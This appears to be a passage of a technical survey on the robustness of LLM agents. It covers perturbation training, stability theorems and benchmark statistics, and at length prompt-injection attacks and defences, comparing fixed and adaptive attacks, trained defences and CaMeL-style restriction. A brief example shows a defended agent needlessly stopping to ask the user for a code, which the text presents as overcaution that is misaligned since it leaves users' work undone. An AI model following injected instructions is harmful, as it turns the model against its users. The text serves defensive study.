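Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots against disturbances to make them more robust, and the same idea can work for language models. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models with unclear users and faulty tools. Training begins without noise. When the success rates with and without noise differ by less than 5 points, the method makes the noise more severe and applies it to more of the runs, up to half. It scores noisy runs only against other noisy runs of the same task, so that the agent does not merely learn that noisy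 runs go badly.

The table shows average success rates in per cent for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench*.

| Training | Retail, no noise | Retail, noise | Delivery, no noise | Delivery, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 24.1 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 31.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Noise in up to half of the runs | 47.6 | 36.4 | 22.3 | 21.5 |
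| Noise in all runs | – | – | 14.8 | 13.3 |

Adding noise to every run nearly cancelled the benefit of training, much as a large fixed radius did for the robots that Satheesh and colleagues trained. Introducing the noise gradually slightly improved ordinary performance, which is possible because ordinary training stops well short of the optimal policy.

After training with noise, the noisy retail score is still 24 per cent below the clean one, compared with 32 per cent after ordinary training. The training noise belongs to the same categories as the test noise, such as vague requests and truncated replies. The gain therefore shows that the agent is better protected against the kinds of noise it trained on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex and change over time.

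### Changing the model instead of the environment

Companies often shrink a model before deploying it, by pruning, which removes parts of the network, or by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. Both change the policy but not the environment. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, measured the effect on agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning on WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that matches a description, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form.

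In the pruning test, the researchers removed the feed-forward channels that scored lowest on a standard measure of importance. These channels are intermediate values that each layer of the network computes. The table compares success rates, in per cent, after ordinary training and after training with the researchers' remedy.

| Change to the model | WebShop, ordinary | WebShop, remedy | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, remedy |
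|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 60.0 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| 5% of channels removed | 49.9 | 55.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |
| 10% of channels removed | 30.1 | 43.9 | 72.4 | 83.2 |
| 20% of channels removed | 2.3 | 12.4 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| 6-bit weights | 45.2 | 55.7 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.6 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 48.1 |

Pruning a fifth of the channels almost eliminated successful purchases. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that language models usually tolerate such changes well when they only answer questions, and that one wrong action can make a long task fail. However, accumulated small errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their examples, a successful purchase takes four or five steps, so pruning must have caused a fatal mistake at roughly half of the steps. In one run with 6-bit weights, the agent chose the right product, colour and size, then clicked on the size eleven more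 times and never bought anything. Larger models that reason before they act may be less fragile, but the experiments do not cover them.

The remedy adds noise during training by multiplying each channel by 1 + ξ, where ξ is a random number with mean zero. It uses less noise on channels to which the training objective is more sensitive. This helped at most of the damage levels, but not with 4-bit weights on WebShop. Training with equal noise on all channels lowered the undamaged WebShop score to 50.6.

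### What the stability theorem guarantees

The theory behind the remedy starts from a definition. Let π^ξ be the policy after a perturbation ξ, and J(π^ξ) its expected return. Perturbations come from a probability distribution ν that contains none larger than δ, and J̄ is the average return over ν. The policy is *probabilistically robust* if

Pr( J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε ) ≥ 1 − β.

The definition requires that the perturbed return rarely fall far below its own average, or never in the uniform version. An agent that always fails after a perturbation meets this definition perfectly, because its return always equals its average of zero. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time under half of the perturbations and 90 per cent under the rest fails the definition for ε = 10 points and β = 0.05, although it does far better than the first agent under every perturbation.

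The stability theorem concerns a single training update. Let D be the change in return that the update brings when the same perturbation applies before and after it. If the average of D over ν is at least m and its variance is at most V, then

Pr( D ≥ m − √( V(1 − β)/β ) ) ≥ 1 − β.

The proof has three steps.

1. For any fixed perturbation, a standard result bounds D from below by an estimate of the improvement minus 4γAα² / (1 − γ)². Here A limits how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's usual choice, and α is the largest change in action probabilities in any state, measured in total variation. Averaging over perturbations gives m.
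2. By Cantelli's inequality, a random quantity with variance V falls t or more below its mean with probability at most V / (V + t²).
3. Setting t = √( V(1 − β)/β ) makes this probability β.

If m is at least t, the perturbed policy is no worse after the update with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.05, the guaranteed average improvement must be at least 4.4 times the standard deviation √V.

A second theorem concerns the sequence of policies produced by many such updates. If the initial policy's perturbed returns vary very little, then every policy to which the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily closely is probabilistically robust. But this condition already makes the initial policy robust by the definition, so the theorem shows that the updates preserve robustness, not that they make a fragile policy robust.

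The condition on each update is also very strict. Suppose ε is a tenth of the range of possible returns and at most 5 per cent of perturbations may give a return below J̄ − ε. Then β for each update can be at most 5 in a million, and the average improvement must be at least 447 standard deviations. The practical algorithm uses rough estimates and does not check this condition, so the support for it comes from the experiments.

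The guarantee of a robust MDP is quite different.

| | Robust MDP | Stability theory |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | The transition kernel, while the policy stays fixed | The policy, while the kernel stays fixed |
| Which changes it covers | Every kernel in the set U | Perturbations drawn at random from ν |
| How often it holds | Always, if the true kernel is in U | With probability at least 1 − β |
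| What it promises | An expected return of at least z | By the definition, a return at most ε below the average perturbed return; by the theorem, a return no lower than before the update |
| What can break it | A true kernel outside U | A perturbation that ν does not describe, or one from the unlucky share β |

A developer who prunes a model makes one deliberate change rather than a random draw from ν, so β is not the probability that this particular pruned model will do badly. A policy that tolerates pruning also has no guarantee against a false tool description, which changes the environment rather than the model.

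### What an average reveals about the worst case

An average success rate limits how common bad conditions can be. If an agent averages 90 per cent success across many conditions, its success rate can be 50 per cent or less in at most a fifth of them, but it could still fail every time in one condition out of ten. The limit applies only to the benchmark's mix of conditions, and *AgentPerturb* gives equal weight to twelve kinds of damage that are unlikely to be equally common in practice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the relevance of such measurements depends on how closely the benchmark reflects deployment.

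The lowest score across the tested conditions is more useful, because the true worst-case score can be no higher. Testers should repeat that condition before relying on the score, since the lowest of several noisy scores is likely to be too low by chance.

Averages also hide inconsistency within a single condition. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o, an older model, completed 61 per cent of retail tasks on one attempt but only 25 per cent on all eight attempts. The second figure would have been 2 per cent if each attempt at every task had had an independent 61 per cent chance of success, and 61 per cent if the agent had always solved the same tasks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore measures consistency over identical runs separately from robustness to rewording and tolerance of failing tools. Even an agent that is perfectly consistent in every tested environment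 could fail in an untested one.

The mean can reveal problems that other summary statistics miss. In *AgentPerturb*, the perturbations raised Hunyuan-3-High's mean cost per successful run by 73 per cent because a few runs became extremely long, while the median barely changed.

Rare disasters are the hardest failures to rule out by testing. Suppose an agent completes 300 perturbed runs, as many as each model made on each benchmark in *AgentPerturb*, without deleting a file it should have kept. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of such a deletion is still about 1 per cent per run. At that rate, the chance of at least one such deletion in the next 100 runs is 63 per cent. The limit also assumes that later runs come from the same mix as the first 300, but an attacker would choose them differently.

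## Adversarial tests and incidents with language model agents

In prompt injection, an LLM agent faces a real opponent. Strangers can write the emails, web pages or shared documents that the agent reads, and can add instructions that serve their own purposes. These instructions enter the same context window as the user's request, and the language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can also try many texts and keep the one that works, whereas accidental faults occur at random.

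### The attacker in the role of nature

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, describe an attacker typical of this research. The attacker can insert text into what one or more tools return, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. The attacker aims to cause an unintended tool call, a disclosure or some other harmful action.

In the language of robust MDPs, opening a web page is an action and the text that comes back is part of the next state. Whoever controls the page therefore chooses part of the transition. (If only the true condition of files and accounts counts as the state, the attacker falsifies an observation instead, which makes planning harder still.)

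The model of nature that best fits an attacker depends on how often the attacker can act. An attacker who watches the agent and rewrites the page before every visit can respond to each state and action, as nature does in an sa-rectangular set. The rectangular worst case is too cautious for uncertainty about the weather, but it may be right for an agent whose tool replies an attacker can rewrite at will. An attacker who posts a single text and never returns has less freedom and is closer to a nature that picks one kernel at the start.

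An attacker's goal can also differ from that of nature in the robust model, which is to minimise the agent's reward. A thief may want a payment and not care whether the user's task succeeds. The robust floor still holds, because the thief's actions are among the choices nature could make, but it applies only to what the reward function measures. In *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83 per cent on users' tasks without an attack and 82 per cent under one type of attack that succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the reward counted only users' finished tasks, this agent would look almost perfectly robust.

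### Why a small radius does not help

Suppose a page normally returns one particular text, and an attacker adds a sentence to it. The old and new distributions over replies have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and their KL divergence is infinite. A total-variation ball large enough to include the attack also contains every other distribution, so a guarantee over that ball provides no information specific to the page.

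Counting changed words instead would put the page with the added sentence close to the original. But a small radius is useful only if similar texts lead to similar results, as camera images that differ by a little noise often do. Changing a few words of an instruction can make an agent pay the attacker instead of the user's bill. A ball that allows up to twenty added words contains every instruction of that length or shorter. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 10⁸⁰ texts, enough to express most things an attacker could want. If an agent follows whatever it reads, its worst-case value over this ball is already that of the worst outcome its tools allow, so a larger radius would hardly lower it.

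A radius can still describe how *often* attacks occur. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection and the agent follows 40 per cent of them, a run that opens 100 random pages has about a 4 per cent chance of a successful attack. This works if the agent comes across injected pages by chance, but an attacker who can guess which pages the agent will open can raise the rate for that agent far above one in 1,000.

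### Attack and defence with fixed texts

Researchers usually report the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The first two are necessary because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero.

Mou and colleagues built a benchmark of 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments. The tasks took about 16 steps each on average. An attacker program searched for places where outsiders could write text that the agent would later read, such as emails or database records, and then used six predefined types of attack. Ordinary code checked the final state of the environment to measure how much of the user's task and the attacker's task the agent had carried out. The table gives the results in per cent, and its averages are simple means over the six attack types.

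| Model | User's tasks, average under attack | Attack success, least effective type | Attack success, average | Attack success, most effective type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 1 | 39 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 1 | 48 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 4 | 30 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 5 | 42 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82 | 1 | 56 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 12 | 36 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38 | 4 | 27 | 43 |

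Earlier benchmarks already used the least effective type of attack, and anyone who had tested GPT-5 with that type alone would have concluded that it was nearly immune. The most effective type varies between models. The type that worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 63 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent against GPT-4.1. The type that worked best against GPT-4.1 succeeded 76 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent against Gemini. Qwen3-4B has the lowest average attack success rate, but it completes so few of its users' tasks that it probably fails at many of the attacker's tasks for the same reason.

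These models have newer successors, and Mou and colleagues warn against reading the scores as estimates of risk in real products. They also used their method to produce training data. After Qwen3-8B was trained on this data, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 36 to 18 per cent on their own benchmark and from 29 to 18 per cent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The model also completed more of its users' tasks on both.

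Dhouib and colleagues aimed for a defence with no downside for the user. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, solves them, and writes injections for the tool replies. A second copy, the student, then learns to behave with the injection present as the frozen copy did without it. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence from the frozen copy's prediction on the clean text to the student's prediction on the text with the injection.

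Ideally, the model would act the same whatever an attacker inserts. The worst-case return over all insertions would then equal the ordinary return, so there would be no need for a radius and no conservatism. Training can only approach this ideal on the injections that the frozen copy happened to write. Even a model that reached it would not protect the user from false data, because a wrong price in a tool's reply looks just like the information the agent is supposed to use.

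The table shows AgentDojo results, in per cent, for two open-weight models. The filter is PromptGuard 2, a classifier that screens tool replies. SecAlign++ is an earlier method that trains the model to answer the user rather than the injection.

| Model and defence | Completed without attack | Completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemma, filter | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
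| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron, none | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 |

The filter more than halves attack success on Gemma, but under attack the agent finishes a third fewer tasks than with no defence. A likely reason is that such filters throw away the whole reply, including the data the user needed.

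SecAlign++ also has a less obvious drawback, which resembles the conservatism of a robust policy. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where tool replies may contain instructions that the agent *should* follow, it lowered Gemma's completion rate without any attack from 61.7 to 45.6 per cent, while with RAISED the rate was 60.0 per cent. In one example from Dhouib and colleagues, a defended model had to change a password. It could have looked up the verification code with its tools, but it stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish the job alone.

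### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Dhouib and colleagues restrict their claims to attacks written without reference to the defended model. Let F be the set of texts in such a test, A the set of all texts an attacker could write, and q(x) the attack success rate of text x. Since F is part of A,

max over x in A of q(x) ≥ max over x in F of q(x).

The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst attack success rate but no upper bound. A larger sample from F doesn't provide one, because it only makes the estimate of the right-hand side more precise. Tests of robots and game-playing programs have the same limitation.

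In practice, attacks that adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with automated ones that observe the result of each attempt and revise the text. Averaged over several defences of the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. For some defences that had very low rates against fixed attacks, the rate reached up to 50 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a large evaluation of published defences, found that those reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break, and it calls the security such scores provide false. On a selected subset of its tests, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human attackers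 between them succeeded every time.

Developers can train an agent against an automated attacker, as Pinto and colleagues did with robots, but a more successful attacker does not always produce a more robust agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing attackers trained by reinforcement learning. One succeeded against Qwen3-4B on 69 per cent of the training tasks and the other on 33 per cent. After the agent was trained by reinforcement learning on the stronger attacker's examples, the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks worked 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent after training on the weaker attacker's examples. Training on the stronger attacker's examples left the agent more vulnerable in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

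According to the explanation He and colleagues favour, both attackers kept rewording the few strategies that had worked, so the agent learned to resist only those. The researchers built an attacker that earns extra reward for successful attacks outside the catalogue of strategies already found. Training the agent on this attacker's examples with the same reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 20 per cent.

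Ordinary adversarial training also made agents worse at completing tasks. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of AgentDojo tasks before training and about 16 per cent after supervised training on examples from either of the older attackers. He and colleagues therefore teach the agent to check, before each step, whether the latest tool reply contains instructions and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's request. They also score individual tokens so the agent can learn which part of a failed run went wrong.

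The next table compares the full method with other trained defences on AgentDojo. All figures are percentages. Each attack column shows the result for the most successful attack of its kind, from five fixed attacks or two adaptive ones. The adaptive attackers had about 250 attempts at each of 40 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task.

| Model and defence | Completed without attack | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Completed under that adaptive attack |
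|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 40.2 | 30.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 29.9 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 93.8 | 33.1 | 70.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 84.5 | 1.4 | 30.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 92.8 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 50.5 | 61.2 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 49.5 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 82.5 |

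(The two completion columns use different tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.)

On Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed attacks succeeded at similar rates against the two defences, 1.4 and 1.2 per cent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded six times as often against SecOPD as against PIPETTE. Adaptive attacks are not always the stronger test, since one of the fixed texts did better against undefended Llama than either adaptive search. Both searches used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write their attempts.

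PIPETTE's results are the best of the three studies because they include attackers that learn from failure, but they are only lower bounds on how often attacks can succeed. The 5 per cent success rate represents two successful attacks in 40 pairs, and its 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 17 per cent even for these attackers. He and colleagues concede that a larger attack budget might succeed more often. They also trained the attacker only against the original model, so it could not discover weaknesses that the defence had created.

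### Figures from the laboratories, and two incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt injection results in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These results can depend heavily on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

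If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 per cent. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts succeed mainly in the easier ones. For a user whose agent faces a determined attacker, the success rate after 200 attempts is more informative than the rate after one.

Newer models do better. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's card for Fable 5. If 0.41 per cent is the rate per attempt, the probability that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 56 per cent. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far more robust.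 Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result until then on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates in OpenAI's tests when attacks came directly through the chat, and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. The second route matters most for agents.

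Both companies have since released stronger models, beginning in September with Claude Fable 5.1, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning applies at least as much to prompt injection tests, because attackers look for settings that the tests missed.

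Attacks have also worked outside benchmarks. Dhouib and colleagues cite one from 2025 that secretly extracted data from productivity software. They also cite an April 2025 security notice in which the company Invariant Labs described how attackers could manipulate agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard. Such cases prove that deployed products were vulnerable, but we can't use them to estimate how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many successful ones went unnoticed.

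### A minimax objective without a minimax theorem

Since testing cannot supply an upper bound on the worst attack success rate, some researchers have turned to game theory. In June 2026, Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, wrote down an objective that looks much like the robust MDP's:

min over π of max over Δ of E[ Σₜ ( ℓ(yₜ) + μ · d(cₜ, cₜ*) ) ].

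Here π is the policy of a controller that selects which text enters the system's memory, and Δ is the sequence of texts that the attacker inserts. The loss ℓ penalises a harmful output yₜ. The distance d measures how far the memory cₜ is from cₜ*, the memory an ideal run would have, and μ is the weight of this second term.

The controller queries three different language models at every turn. It scores an answer higher the more previously accepted claims support it and the more the models agree on it, and lower the more it would change the memory. The controller then selects the answer with the highest score. If accepting that answer would change the memory too much, the controller returns to an earlier version of the memory.

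Unlike robust value iteration, this method has no supporting theorem. Jamshidi and colleagues do not prove that choosing the highest score even approximately minimises the worst-case loss, and they leave convergence guarantees to future work. The controller also cannot compute the objective, because it does not have access to the ideal memory cₜ*.

Their assumptions would also limit any future guarantee. The attacker can control at most one of the three models at any turn, and each inserted text must have an anomaly score of at most ε. The score reflects signs such as a change of topic or a contradiction. The limit ε acts as the radius of an uncertainty set and has the same weakness, since a text can stay on topic and still redirect the agent.

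With the controller, no attack succeeded in an experiment of 500 turns, 172 of which included an attack. A single model without the controller had an injection success rate of 17.8 per cent. That rate counts all 500 turns, so if only attacked turns can fail, about half of the attacks on the single model succeeded. The improvement is large, but with no successes in 172 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

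The experiment's design makes the result harder to interpret. Jamshidi and colleagues tested every version of the controller against the same schedule of attacks, which makes the versions comparable, but they did not search for the texts that would do the most damage to the full version. Whether an attack counts as successful also depends partly on the controller's own behaviour, such as whether it restored an earlier memory. They report utility as a score built from risk and stability, not as the share of users' tasks completed, so it is unclear how much the controller interferes with those tasks.

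### Limiting what the agent can do

Ordinary program code around the model provides a different kind of guarantee. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets, using an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits secrets that a programmer can specify in advance, but an agent that acts through tools needs broader protection, because the same payment can be right for one request and wrong for another.

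CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, derives the permitted actions from the user's request. One language model reads only that request and writes a plan as a short program. Another language model extracts information from the untrusted text but has no access to tools. Code outside both models runs the plan and enforces rules about what each tool may do.

The reason this works fits in two lines. Let u be the user's request, x the untrusted text and A(u) the set of actions that the plan allows. Since x plays no part in writing the plan, A(u) is the same for every x, so no text can add an action to it. This holds for every member of the enormous set of possible texts, without a radius and however many attempts the attacker makes. In return, it depends on several assumptions:

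- The user's request is genuine, and the plan allows no more than the user wants.
- The plan-writing model never sees untrusted text. He and colleagues point out that it may plan again after a program error, so the error message must not contain any either.
- The tools and the code that runs the plan work correctly.

The guarantee covers which actions can occur, but it gives no lower bound on reward, because the plan still uses information from x. If the plan is to summarise a document, an attacker can make the summary false. If the plan is to buy the cheapest of five products, an attacker can change which one the agent buys by falsifying the prices.

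He et al. also measured how CaMeL affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, CaMeL lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3 to 1.7 per cent. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 57.7 per cent of tasks and the undefended agent 61.9 per cent. Under attack, they completed 37.1 and 44.5 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the defended agent completed slightly more tasks than the undefended one without an attack (41.2 against 40.2 per cent) but fewer under attack (28.0 against 33.1 per cent). The few successful attacks do not necessarily contradict the guarantee, since an attacker's goal may require only actions that the plan already permits.

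Some of this loss in completed tasks is unavoidable when an agent's plan is fixed in advance, because some legitimate tasks require the agent to read something before anyone can know what it should do next. For example, a website may reply that it has sent a confirmation code by email. If the plan did not anticipate that step, the agent cannot finish the task. Trained defences such as RAISED and PIPETTE let the agent adapt to what it reads, so they complete more tasks, but an attacker can still influence what the agent does next.

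Whether a trained or a restricted agent is better depends on how much damage an attack can do. Suppose the trained agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks under attack, and the restricted one completes 60 per cent but cannot take the harmful action. Each completed task is worth 1, and a successful attack does damage L. If attacks on the trained agent succeed 1 per cent of the time, it is better when L is below 30. If an adaptive attacker succeeds 10 per cent of the time, L must be below 3. A user who wants an assistant to sort newsletters can probably accept either attack success rate. For an agent that can empty a bank account, the choice depends on the worst-case success rate, which no test can put an upper limit on. Dhouib and colleagues advise against using their training as a substitute for access controls and restricted tools.
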